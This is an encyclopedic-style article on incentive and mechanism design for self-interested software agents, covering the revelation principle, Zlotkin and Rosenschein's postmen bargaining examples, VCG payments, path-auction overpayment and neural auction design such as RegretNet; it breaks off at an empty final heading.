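# Incentive design for multi-agent systems: how rules keep self-interested agents from undermining a system

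## Self-interested software agents and the turn to designed incentives

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several programs, called agents, each choose their own actions and affect one another. The agents often belong to different owners. For example, two advertisers' bidding programs compete for the same space on a web page, and two telephone companies' routing computers pass traffic over each other's lines, each for a company that wants to keep its own costs down. No one can reprogram all of these agents to cooperate, but someone can often choose the rules for how they interact, including which messages an agent may send, who gets what as a result, and who pays. Incentive design is the study of how to choose those rules so that an agent that serves only its owner has no reason to damage the shared system.

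Most of the theory comes from economics, and computer scientists began applying this style of reasoning to software agents in the mid-1980s. They had in mind programs whose designers had specified every move. Many of today's agents are language-model agents, which are large language models that plan and act through tools, in a loop, on someone's behalf. The basic vocabulary is the same for both.

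### Games, mechanisms and honest reports

A game is any situation in which a participant's result also depends on what the others do. A strategy is a participant's full plan for playing the game, and a payoff is what the result is worth to that participant. Suppose two agents with different owners send data over one link. Each can keep to an agreed rate or flood the link with traffic. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first agent's payoff and the second is the other agent's.

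| | Second agent keeps to the rate | Second agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent keeps to the rate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent floods** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Flooding is a dominant strategy here, meaning that it is at least as good for the agent as any other strategy, whatever the other agent does. An agent that floods gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps to the rate, and 1 instead of 0 if the other floods, so both flood. This is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Social welfare, the sum of all agents' values for an outcome, is 2 in this equilibrium but would have been 6 if both had kept to the rate. Neither program malfunctioned, since each did what was best for its owner.

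Now let the operator of the link charge 2 to any agent that floods. Flooding yields 2 or −1, keeping to the rate still yields 3 or 0, and so keeping to the rate has become the dominant strategy. The operator has not touched a line of either program. (Such a charge is a simple taxation scheme, an extra cost on an action that changes which outcomes are equilibria.)

Many games have no dominant strategy. *Computational-Mechanism Design* (Dash, Jennings and Parkes, 2003) ranks the alternatives by how much each agent must know. With a dominant strategy, an agent needs no beliefs about the others. In a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, the weakest that designers commonly use, each agent does best only on average, and only if it has correct beliefs about how the others' private circumstances are distributed and can rely on them to be rational. These are strong assumptions for a system that strangers' programs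 can enter and leave at will.

The operator of the link also had an easier job because it could see the agents' payoffs, which a designer usually cannot. An agent's private information about itself, such as its costs, values, goals or abilities, is called its type, and the designer has to work without knowing it. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into an outcome and, often, payments. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2024) explains the idea with an example from the economist Eric Maskin. A parent wants to divide a cake so that each of two children feels they have at least half, but doesn't know how the children value different parts of it. The parent therefore has Bill cut the cake and Mary choose a piece. Bill expects Mary to take the piece she prefers, so he cuts two pieces that he values equally. Both children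 then feel they have at least half, and the parent doesn't need to learn what either one likes.

The cake also shows what a mechanism can fail to do. If Bill happens to know that Mary cares only about the icing, he can put most of the icing on a small piece and keep a large plain one for himself. His best cut depends on what he knows about her. A strategy-proof mechanism rules this sort of calculation out: honest reporting is a dominant strategy. In symbols, for every agent *i*,

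*u*ᵢ( *f*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ ) ≥ *u*ᵢ( *f*(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ ).

Here θᵢ is the agent's true type, θ′ᵢ is any other type it might report, θ₋ᵢ is the other agents' reports, *f* is the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and *u*ᵢ is the value of the outcome to the agent given its true type. The inequality must hold for every true type, every false report and every combination of reports from the others. Strategy-proofness is the strongest form of incentive compatibility. Weaker forms may require only that honesty, and obedience where actions matter, be best for each agent if the others comply.

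When owners can choose whether their agents take part, the rules must also ensure that no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. This condition is called voluntary participation or, in economics, individual rationality. Dash and colleagues distinguish a version that holds on average from one that holds every time, and the difference matters to an owner who cannot absorb an occasional loss.

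The revelation principle spares designers most of the search through possible procedures, with any number of rounds, offers and counter-offers, to find out what rules can achieve. If a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, another mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking each agent for its type and giving the agent a reason to answer truthfully. Dash and colleagues present the short proof as a reduction. It starts with any mechanism and the strategies that agents play in its equilibrium, then constructs a new mechanism that collects reported types and plays those strategies on the agents' behalf. An agent that misreports only causes the new mechanism to play a worse strategy for it than the one it would have chosen, so it has no reason to lie.

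The principle is more useful for proofs than for designing mechanisms. It ignores all the computation and communication a mechanism requires, and it assumes that an agent can describe its type completely. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, point out that simple strategies for the agents may require a complicated mechanism. They also relax the economists' strict standard that every equilibrium of a game be good. They require only one good equilibrium, since the people who build the agents can meet and agree on it. That is reasonable for a handful of manufacturers, but much less so for thousands of owners who have never heard of one another.

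### From benevolent agents to rules of encounter

Research on distributed artificial intelligence began with distributed problem solving, in which one designer builds all the agents and gives them a common goal, so questions about incentives did not arise. The best-known early scheme was Reid Smith's contract net of the late 1970s, in which one computer announces a task, others bid for it, and the first computer awards it. This resembles a market, but the bidders have nothing at stake and bid because Smith programmed them to.

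Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named the unspoken premise the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. Their examples were automated secretaries that arrange meetings for different bosses, and autonomous vehicles from two allied armies with different missions. They described each encounter with a payoff table and let the agents make binding promises, which the simplest models leave out. Each agent names the set of joint moves it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fair arbiter picks a joint move from the overlap, and both agents must carry it out.

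One of their tables shows how a binding promise can help both agents. The first agent does better with its first move whatever the second agent does. The second agent foresees this and picks its own second move, so each gets 2. Another cell in the table would give them 3 and 5, but neither agent can reach it alone, because the first would have to give up its dominant move and trust the second to respond in kind. A promise that binds both lets them reach that cell, but it requires someone who can enforce it, and the paper simply assumes that such an enforcer exists.

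An account on the website of the Hebrew University, where Rosenschein later worked, credits the 1985 paper with widening the field to systems of several self-interested agents. The name "multi-agent systems" at first referred only to this new branch, but later came to cover the whole field. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast the branch with distributed problem solving, where a researcher who finds that a certain behaviour helps the system can impose it on every agent at design time. In the new branch, the researcher can only arrange the environment so that each owner finds the behaviour worth building in. Zlotkin and Rosenschein make the same point against the "social laws", somewhat like traffic rules, that other researchers were then proposing for artificial agents. Everyone may be better off if all the agents obey, but a single agent might do better still by breaking the law, and nothing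 in the approach prevents its owner from building it that way.

Rosenschein set out the programme in an invited lecture at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Chambéry in September 1993. He described a standards committee of engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony deciding how their customers' pocket computers would schedule meetings with one another. The engineers cannot dictate what goes into a competitor's product, but they can agree on a protocol, and a theorist can tell them beforehand which protocols would reward manipulation. In another example, a telephone collects bids from long-distance carriers for each call. If the winner is paid what it bid, a carrier that could profitably charge 18 cents a minute may try 21, and will spend money on guessing its rivals' costs. Rosenschein's remedy was to pay the winner the second-lowest bid, a form of second-price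 auction. He and Gilad Zlotkin published the book *Rules of Encounter* in 1994.

The 1996 article, which treats one part of this work more fully, lists what such a committee might want from a protocol. The protocol should waste nothing and be stable, so that no manufacturer gains by building a different agent. It should also use few resources, work without a central decision maker and treat all makes of agent alike. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that stability comes before efficiency, because an arrangement will not stay efficient for long if someone can profit by abandoning it.

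Economists had studied this problem much earlier. Chremos and Malikopoulos trace mechanism design to Leonid Hurwicz, who asked how a central body should manage selfish agents when a good result depends on information that only they hold. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates Hurwicz's founding papers to 1960–1973 and the revelation principle to 1973–1979. Hurwicz, Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for the theory.

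A second tradition grew up in Moscow in the same years. In 1969 Vladimir Burkov, of the Institute of Control Sciences, formulated the theory of active systems, which concerns organisations whose subordinate units have their own interests and may distort the figures they report to the centre. His "fair play principle" corresponds to the revelation principle. Roughly, the centre gives each unit the plan that suits it best according to the data it reported, so the unit has no reason to misreport. Novikov, who leads the later branch of that school, records that the two traditions did not cite each other in their early years. He also mentions that a Kazakh offshoot of the school used incentive-compatible planning in metallurgical plants in the 1980s.

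Economic theory did not carry over to computers intact. In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen named the computational version algorithmic mechanism design and asked what happens to the economists' results when the designer must also compute the outcome in reasonable time. Four years later, Dash and colleagues called mechanism design in its original form "a beautiful but brittle endeavor". It assumes that agents can work out their preferences over every possible outcome, that a central computer can find the best one, that messages use no resources and always arrive, and that the set of agents stays fixed, but software violates all of these assumptions. Dash and colleagues also argued against assigning the economics and the computing to separate teams, since each affects the other. For example, a designer might discourage a harmful strategy by making it too hard to compute.

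The term "incentive engineering" entered the multi-agent literature in 2011, when Ulle Endriss, Sarit Kraus, Jérôme Lang and Michael Wooldridge used it for the problem of a principal who taxes agents' actions to steer them towards a chosen outcome. Later authors use it more loosely. In *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI*, Koohy, Buermann and colleagues (2024) apply it to rewards of any sort, including recognition and social benefits, that a system keeps adjusting in response to feedback. They also warn that incentive compatibility achieves nothing if people do not understand it and keep misreporting because they believe it helps them, a problem that may turn out to matter for machines too.

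Zlotkin and Rosenschein expected game theory to fit software better than it fits people. People are inconsistent and do not settle on a complete strategy in advance, they wrote in 1996, whereas a program does. It has "no emotions, no humor, no fears", and it contains an explicit number for how good each result is. This was a fair description of the programs of the time, but it does not fit a language-model agent, whose owner gives it instructions in ordinary prose and writes down neither a strategy nor a payoff. According to Novikov, learning systems have been both taking part in mechanisms and designing them since 2023. Experiments are needed to find out whether these systems behave like the agents of the theory.

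### Two postmen and a hidden letter

*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) gives the example that best shows what a change of rules can do. Two postmen arrive at the post office, each with a bag of letters to deliver before returning. They care only about how far they walk. A postman who is already going to a street can deliver the other's letter there without walking farther, so the two have good reason to trade letters before they set out. If they fail to agree, each delivers his own.

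The town is a ring of eight addresses, one unit apart, with the post office at one of them. Postman 1 has a letter for the house next to the post office and another for a house three units away in the opposite direction. Postman 2 has one letter, for the house directly across the ring, four units away. Alone, each would walk 8 units, but one postman could deliver all three letters in a single circuit of the ring, which is also 8 units. If both declare their letters honestly, they toss a coin to decide who walks the circuit and who stays behind, so each expects to walk 4 units.

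But the bags are opaque, and postman 1 can hide the letter for the house next door. His errand now appears to be 6 units long, so he cannot reasonably agree to walk the full circuit, which is longer. Postman 2 has to walk 8 units anyway and passes the other declared address on the way. The only efficient division that both can accept therefore gives all the declared letters to postman 2. Postman 1 waits until his colleague has left, delivers the hidden letter and is back after 2 units. The lie cuts his walk from an expected 4 units to a certain 2. Postman 2 gains nothing from the trade, and nobody will discover the lie.

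The trick works because the letters can't be divided finely. A small false statement shifts the agreement from an even coin toss to the other postman delivering everything, with no options in between. Zlotkin and Rosenschein added those options by having the postmen bargain over lotteries in which one of them delivers everything with some probability *p* and the other does so with probability 1 − *p*.

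Write *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the costs the two have declared and *C* for the cost of the combined round. Postman 1 appears to save *c*₁ − *pC* and postman 2 appears to save *c*₂ − (1 − *p*)*C*. The bargaining procedure picks the deal with the largest product of savings, a standard that goes back to John Nash's work on fair bargains. The two savings always add up to *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *C*, so their product is largest when they are equal, and that gives

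*p* = ½ + (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / 2*C*.

With honest declarations all three costs are 8 and *p* is one half, as before. If postman 1 hides his letter, *c*₁ drops to 6 and *p* drops to 3/8. He is less likely to get the long walk, but he no longer escapes it. When he does walk the circuit he passes the house next door and drops off the hidden letter at no extra cost. When he does not, he still has to make his private trip of 2 units. He expects to walk

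3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4¼,

which is a quarter of a unit more than honesty would have cost him. The lie hurts his colleague more, whose expected walk rises from 4 units to 5, but that is no reason for a selfish postman to tell it. Nobody has searched a bag or punished anyone.

A postman can also invent letters. The 1996 article gives an example in a town whose roads form a tree. Both postmen have letters for a house one unit from the post office and another two units away down a different road, so each would walk 6 units alone. If they are honest, they split the letters and toss a coin for the shorter road, which saves each of them 3 units on average. If postman 1 falsely claims to have another letter for a house three units beyond the nearer one, he supposedly has to take that road himself, because delivering there would make postman 2 walk farther than he would alone. Since the letter doesn't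 exist, postman 1 walks only to the nearer house and back, and saves 4 units.

Under the lottery, this phantom letter doubles postman 1's declared cost to 12, so he draws the full round with probability 3/4 and his expected saving falls from 3 units to 1½. He also risks discovery, because with probability 1/4 postman 2 draws the round and asks for the letter, which does not exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use that risk to deal with phantom letters in general. Some phantom letters might benefit the liar if nobody checked, but a large enough penalty deters any lie that might be exposed. In 1989 they assumed an infinite penalty, which is sufficient for the mathematics but which a real post office could not impose.

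The repair fails if a postman can write the missing letter on the spot. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call such a letter a decoy. In their example, postman 1 would walk 6 units alone, postman 2 would walk 4, and one trip for everything takes 7. Honest declarations save each of them 1½ units. If postman 1 instead declares a decoy for a house on his own route, it adds nothing to his walk alone. But the house is far from any sensible combined route, so the combined trip now appears to take 9 units, and the apparent saving shrinks to half a unit each. When the round falls to postman 1, he leaves out the decoy and walks only 7, so his real saving is about 1.72 units, while postman 2 saves only half a unit. Postman 1 can construct a decoy that may help him and cannot hurt him even if he knows only that his own errand is the longer one.

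The scope of the repair depends on how adding tasks to a load changes its total cost. The 1996 article sorts tasks into three nested classes and states theorems for each.

| Class of tasks | How costs combine | Example | False declarations that can still pay under the full-round lottery, by the 1996 theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Postmen on any map | Decoys, and phantoms where no penalty applies |
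| Concave | In addition, an extra batch never adds more to a large load than to a smaller load contained in it | Queries to a shared database | None |
| Modular | Two sets together cost the sum of their separate costs, less the cost of the overlap | Faxes, at a fixed price per connection | None |

The table does not cover some ordinary tasks, such as deliveries by couriers who need not return to the depot. A delivery one unit to the left requires travelling 1 unit, and so does a delivery one unit to the right, but making both requires travelling 3. The lottery also has to cover the whole round. If the agents may bargain over lotteries between other divisions of the work, an agent can gain by hiding a task even in the modular class.

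The two entries of "none" look too strong, and so does the theorem behind the first row, that hiding a task never benefits an agent. Suppose that agent 1 has faxes for Paris, London and Tokyo, and agent 2 has faxes for Paris and London. A connection costs 2 to Paris, 2 to London and 4 to Tokyo. Honest declarations are 8 and 4, the combined job costs 8, and the formula above gives agent 1 the job with probability 3/4, at an expected cost of 6. If agent 1 hides its Paris fax, it declares 6 and the probability falls to 5/8. Its true expected cost is then 5/8 × 8 + 3/8 × 2 = 5¾, so hiding the fax benefits agent 1 even in the best-behaved class. The lottery deters hiding because an agent must do its hidden task itself whenever the other agent draws the job. But the agent with more work usually draws the job, and agent 1 must then connect to Paris anyway for agent 2's fax, so its hidden fax adds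 no cost. The ring town example did not show this problem because the two postmen's honest errands were equally long.

The basic idea still holds, since a change of rules did make a profitable lie unprofitable, but the guarantee can be narrow. Before relying on the result, a designer needs to know what kind of task the agents will bring, whether they can manufacture evidence for a false claim, and how evenly the work is spread.

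### Ways to undermine a system

So far the postmen have cheated only by misreporting what they know. Zlotkin and Rosenschein ruled out other kinds of cheating by assumption, but their assumptions seldom hold in real systems.

They assumed that each postman can check whether the other has done what he agreed to do. Without that check, a postman can shirk by accepting his colleague's letters and dumping them in a ditch. Honest declarations during bargaining do not prevent this, because the shirking happens afterward. A software agent can shirk in the same way by accepting a computing job and returning a plausible guess.

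They also assumed that the procedure would be carried out correctly, with both postmen declaring their letters at the same moment and the coin being fair. But someone has to collect the declarations and toss the coin, and in a system without a trusted centre, one of the agents must do it. An agent that can read the other's declaration before sending its own, or drop a message it was supposed to pass on, can tamper with the procedure even while its own report is truthful.

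There were only two postmen, and everyone could see who they were, but on an open network a new identity may be very easy to create. If an office divides the savings from cooperation equally among all registered carriers, a postman who registers under two names and splits his bag between them can collect two shares.

Finally, with only two postmen, neither had anyone to conspire with. With three, two of them can agree beforehand what each will declare, so that the third does most of the walking. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that no agent gains by changing its own report while the others' reports stay the same, and colluding agents change their reports together.

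## Payments that make honest reporting the best strategy

The lotteries that kept the postmen honest involved no money. A designer who can also move money between agents can do much more. The simplest example is Rosenschein's telephone auction, which pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid. Suppose three carriers can handle a call for 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If all three bid their costs, the first carrier wins, receives 20 cents a minute and makes a 2-cent profit.

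The winning carrier would gain nothing by bidding higher or lower. It would still win and receive 20 cents if it bid 10 or 19, because its own bid doesn't set its price, and it would lose the call if it bid 21. The second carrier could win by bidding below 18 cents, but then it would receive 18 cents for a call that costs it 20.

Let *m* be the lowest rival bid. A carrier that wins receives *m* whatever it bid, so it wants to win if its cost is below *m* and lose if its cost is above *m*. Bidding its cost ensures the right outcome in both cases. The carrier doesn't need to know or estimate *m*, so honesty is a dominant strategy. William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961 in the form that sellers use, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

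### From one call to any decision

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea from auctions to any choice among outcomes. The general rule is called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and Novikov dates the three men's results to 1961–1973. Each agent *i* reports a value *v̂*ᵢ(*o*) for every possible outcome *o*, with costs counted as negative values. Two rules then determine the outcome and the payments.

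- **Choice:** pick the outcome *o*\* with the highest reported total, Σⱼ *v̂*ⱼ(*o*).
- **Payment:** agent *i* pays *W*₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v̂*ⱼ(*o*\*), where *W*₋ᵢ is the highest total that the other agents could have reached without agent *i*.

Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others, and receives money if that loss is negative. Without the first telephone carrier, the others would have carried the call at a cost of 20 cents, but with it they bear no cost. The carrier's payment is −20 − 0 = −20, so it receives 20 cents.

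The proof that honesty is best takes only a few lines. Let *v*ᵢ be the agent's true values. Its payoff is its true value for the chosen outcome minus its payment:

[ *v*ᵢ(*o*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v̂*ⱼ(*o*\*) ] − *W*₋ᵢ.

Agent *i*'s report cannot change *W*₋ᵢ. The bracket is total welfare, calculated from the agent's true values and the others' reports, and the agent can affect it only by changing which outcome the mechanism picks. If the agent reports truthfully, the mechanism picks the outcome that maximizes the bracket, so a lie can at best do equally well. This holds whether or not the other agents are honest, so the mechanism is strategy-proof.

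Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, give a more general form of the payment, in which any function of the other agents' reports can replace *W*₋ᵢ. Honest reporting remains the best strategy whichever function is used. With *W*₋ᵢ, however, an honest agent's payoff is the amount by which its presence raises the total, as Dash and colleagues point out. No honest agent therefore loses by taking part, as long as an agent's presence never lowers the total that the group can reach.

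### Paying 13 for a route that costs 5

Nisan and Ronen's example is a communication network in which each link has a different owner, and only that owner knows what it costs to carry a message over the link. A buyer wants the cheapest route between two points. VCG pays the owner of each link on that route the cost of the cheapest route that avoids the link, minus the cost of the other links on the chosen route. For example, the cheapest route might have two links, which cost 2 and 3, while the best route that avoids both costs 9.

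| Link | True cost | Cheapest route without it | Rest of the chosen route | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The buyer pays 13 for a route that costs 5, which is more than the 9 the rival route costs its owners. Either of the route's two links alone could have cost up to 4 more before the buyer switched to the rival. Each link's owner therefore receives the link's cost plus the full saving of 4, although the route saves only 4 in total.

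If the chosen route *P* has *n* links and the best rival *Q* shares none of them, the buyer pays *c*(*P*) + *n*(*c*(*Q*) − *c*(*P*)), where *c* is cost. For example, if *P* costs 5 and has ten links, and *Q* costs 9, the buyer pays 45. An owner can exploit this by passing off one link as several, a kind of false-name bid. Owners can also collude: if *P* has two links and both owners declare a cost of zero, they collect 9 each. The formula also requires a rival route, so Nisan and Ronen assume that the network stays connected when any one link is removed. Otherwise, the price of an indispensable link would be infinite.

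Changing the payment formula cannot eliminate overpayment. In *Frugality in Path Auctions*, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz studied mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy and no link loses by taking part. They proved that for every such mechanism, on a network with two separate routes, there are costs for which the buyer must pay at least *c*(*P*) + ½*k*(*c*(*Q*) − *c*(*P*)), where *c*(*P*) is the cost of the cheaper route, *c*(*Q*) is the cost of the other, and *k* is the number of links on whichever route has fewer.

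The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the links on each route bid the same total *L*, and then one link on each route raises its bid by a small amount *ε*. The mechanism has to choose a route for every such pair of raised bids. Counting these choices shows that some raised bid on one route, say *Q*, loses against at least *k*/2 of the possible raised bids on the other route, *P*. If the bids on *P* return to *L* while that one bid on *Q* stays raised, *P* wins, and at least *k*/2 of its links could each have bid *ε* more and still won. A strategy-proof mechanism must pay a winner the highest bid with which it would still have won, so it pays each of those links at least *ε* more than it bid.

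The result concerns the worst case. A buyer who knows how costs are distributed can pay much less on average, and Elkind and colleagues found the mechanism with the lowest expected payment. For several natural distributions, the buyer pays at most a logarithmic factor more than the true cost under this mechanism, compared with about √*n* times the true cost under VCG.

### When the best outcome is too hard to find

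VCG requires finding the best outcome, which may be impractical. In a combinatorial auction, agents bid on bundles of items. One agent might offer $200 for a television, $150 for a video recorder, $450 for the pair and only $200 for two recorders. Thirty items make more than a billion bundles, so even listing their values is a burden. Choosing the best allocation is NP-complete, and every known general method can become impractically slow as the auction grows. Guaranteeing a result within a factor slightly below the square root of the number of items from the best is just as hard. VCG also requires solving the problem once with all the agents and again with each agent left out in turn.

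Nisan and Ronen showed in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) that combining the VCG payment formula with a fast method for finding a good allocation usually means honest reporting is no longer the best strategy. In their smallest example, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A defective algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob gets it for $1 million. Alice would do better to declare $1.5 million, which puts her in second place, for a gain of $1 million. Bob then has a reason to bid less than Alice, and so on. No agent has a dominant strategy, and Carol may well end up with the item.

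VCG payments tie each agent's payoff to total welfare, so an agent that sees the algorithm missing a better outcome has a reason to lie to steer the algorithm towards it. Nisan and Ronen proved that a VCG-style combinatorial auction can be strategy-proof only if it optimises perfectly over some fixed set of allocations. If that set leaves out anything useful, the auction will sometimes deny an item to the only agent that wants it. For buying routes and similar tasks, they proved that a strategy-proof VCG-style mechanism either always finds the cheapest solution or, for some costs, does arbitrarily badly. The proofs do not cover randomised algorithms or bounded values, and a few strategy-proof auctions do not use VCG-style payments.

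A designer can also limit the mechanism to a small fixed set of allocations. Selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder is fast and strategy-proof, and with three bidders it achieves at least a third of the best possible welfare. Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism instead keeps the fast algorithm and lets each agent submit an appeal along with its honest report. An appeal is a set of alternative figures on which to run the algorithm again. The mechanism keeps whichever result is best according to the values the agents declared. An agent that thinks a lie might help can therefore submit it as an appeal at no risk. Honest reporting is still not a dominant strategy, because an agent might gain from a lie it has not thought of, but it has no reason to tell that lie.

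Sometimes total welfare is the wrong goal. Suppose five machines with different owners must finish five jobs as early as possible. One machine needs 59 minutes for any job and the others need 60. A second-price auction for each job is strategy-proof and minimises the total work, but it gives all five jobs to the fastest machine, which takes 295 minutes. Giving each machine one job would take only 60. Nisan and Ronen (2001) proved that no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the optimum.

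### Money that has to come from somewhere

In the earlier example, the network buyer covered the difference between what the links cost and what they were paid. A group of agents with no outside buyer has nobody to do that. Suppose two agents share a server and must choose between two configurations. The first agent gains 5 from configuration A, and the second gains 3 from configuration B. VCG picks A and charges the first agent 3, the loss it causes the second. That money has to leave the group, because if it went to the second agent, that agent would claim that B is worth 4.9 to it and collect 4.9.

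Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents may have any values, Groves mechanisms are the only ones that always choose the best outcome and make honesty a dominant strategy. They also proved that none of these mechanisms balances its payments in every case. Holmstrom (1979) studied narrower sets of possible values and showed with an example that, for some of them, other mechanisms can also have both properties.

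A designer can make the payments balance by giving up some welfare or some of the incentive to report honestly. One method ignores one agent's preferences when choosing the outcome and gives that agent everything the others pay, which sacrifices little welfare in a large group. Dash and colleagues mention that the designer can also keep the payments close to VCG while making them balance, though honest reporting is then no longer always the best strategy, or can keep honest reporting the best strategy and forgo some worthwhile trades.

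Trade between two parties has a limit of its own, and here even a weaker kind of honesty is out of reach. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with one indivisible object and one possible buyer. Each knows only their own value for the object. The two values are independent, and each comes from a continuous distribution with positive density throughout an interval. The intervals overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both parties value money linearly. Under these conditions, no mechanism can satisfy all of the following requirements:

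- honest reporting is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium;
- neither party, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then;
- no outsider puts in money.

VCG meets the first three. If the seller's value is 4 and the buyer's is 10, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10, so an outsider has to supply 6, which is the whole gain from the trade. Without a subsidy, some trades that would benefit both sides must fail. When each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best self-financing rule lets the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

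Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the theorem depends on the value of money being linear, and that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if their wealth affects their choices enough. An earlier version of the paper also cites several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The loss of efficiency may therefore be small in a market with many software agents but substantial in a negotiation between two.

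VCG itself needs the same assumption about money, called quasi-linearity, that an agent's payoff is its value for the outcome plus or minus any money it receives or pays. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), call this "quite unrealistic". It implies that the agent is neutral towards risk, doesn't care what happens to its friends or enemies, and values money independently of everything else. A spending limit violates the assumption. If an agent values a job's result at 10 but its owner lets it spend only 4, an honest bid of 10 may win at a price of 7, which the agent cannot pay. If it bids 4, it may lose to an agent that values the result at 5.

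### Letting a computer search for the rules

VCG is meant to work for agents with any values. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, which gives up that generality and has a computer search for the best rules for one particular situation. The designer lists the agents, the possible outcomes, each agent's possible types and their probabilities, and the goal. The program returns a table that assigns an outcome to every combination of reported types so that no agent gains by misreporting. The table need not involve money. The approach may also get around an impossibility theorem, because such theorems often exclude only rules that work for every possible set of preferences, and the designer may know that the problematic preferences will not occur.

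If every entry in the table must be a definite outcome, finding the best table is NP-complete even with two agents. Conitzer and Sandholm then allowed each entry to be a lottery, and the problem became a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities *p*(*o* | θ) of each outcome *o* when the agents report the types θ. With expected payoffs in place of certain ones, the condition for strategy-proofness becomes

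Σₒ *p*(*o* | θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(θᵢ, *o*) ≥ Σₒ *p*(*o* | θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(θᵢ, *o*)

which is linear in the unknowns, as is expected welfare. Lotteries never make the best achievable result worse and sometimes improve it, much as the postmen's lottery filled the gap between two crude divisions of the letters. But the table grows quickly. Ten agents with ten types each can send ten billion combinations of reports.

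Researchers turned to neural networks mainly for a different goal, maximising a seller's revenue. In 1981, Roger Myerson found the auction that maximises revenue from a single item. For several items, *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) still described the general problem as unsolved. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Even in simple settings, the best auction may need a huge menu of options, complex randomisation, and allocations that jump as bids change.

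RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the table with a network that takes the bids as input and produces allocations and payments. The structure of the network can guarantee some requirements, for example that it never gives the same item to two bidders. Honesty, as *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) explains, enters as a penalty during training. The penalty depends on each bidder's regret, the most that the bidder could have gained by lying, averaged over sampled values:

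regretᵢ = E[ max over *v*′ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*v*′ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ) ].

Here *v*ᵢ is the bidder's true value, *v*′ᵢ is a possible lie, *v*₋ᵢ is the other bids, and *u*ᵢ is the bidder's payoff, calculated from the true value in both terms. Training repeatedly draws sample values, searches for each bidder's most profitable lie, and adjusts the network to raise revenue and reduce the gain from that lie.

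The result is a network in which bidders gain very little on average by lying. The RegretNet implementation in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) tolerates a regret of at most 0.0001. But even when the average is tiny, a bidder can gain a lot in a rare case, and the search during training may have missed the best lie. According to *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026), this lack of guarantees led to later work on certifying regret with integer programming. Such exact checks are slow. In the work on correlated bidders, checking the allocation network took between 21 and 100 minutes for ten single-item auctions.

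A small regret, meaning a small possible gain from misreporting, may not interest a human bidder but may still be worth exploiting with software agents. Conitzer and Sandholm warned in 2002 that an expert needs to write a manipulative reporting program only once and can then copy it to large numbers of agents, so small gains can add up.

Designers can avoid the regret altogether if they accept a narrower choice of rules. In *MIRT* (2026), a trained network selects a set of candidate outcomes without using the bids. The mechanism then picks the best candidate according to the bids and charges VCG payments, which makes it exactly strategy-proof. Selling everything as one bundle follows the same principle, except that here a network chooses the fixed set. The designer loses any better outcome outside the set. The *Duality* paper trains networks to compute certified upper bounds on the revenue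 any honest auction could raise, so that a seller can see how far a learned auction falls short.

*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) drops the requirement that bids be honest. It trains the auction together with networks that represent the bidders, so that the auction is optimized for the bids strategic bidders would make. The revelation principle implies that honest auctions could do equally well in theory, but they may be harder to find or to run. The drawback of the paper's method is that the predicted result depends on real bidders finding the same equilibrium as the simulated ones.

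### Agents that describe themselves in prose

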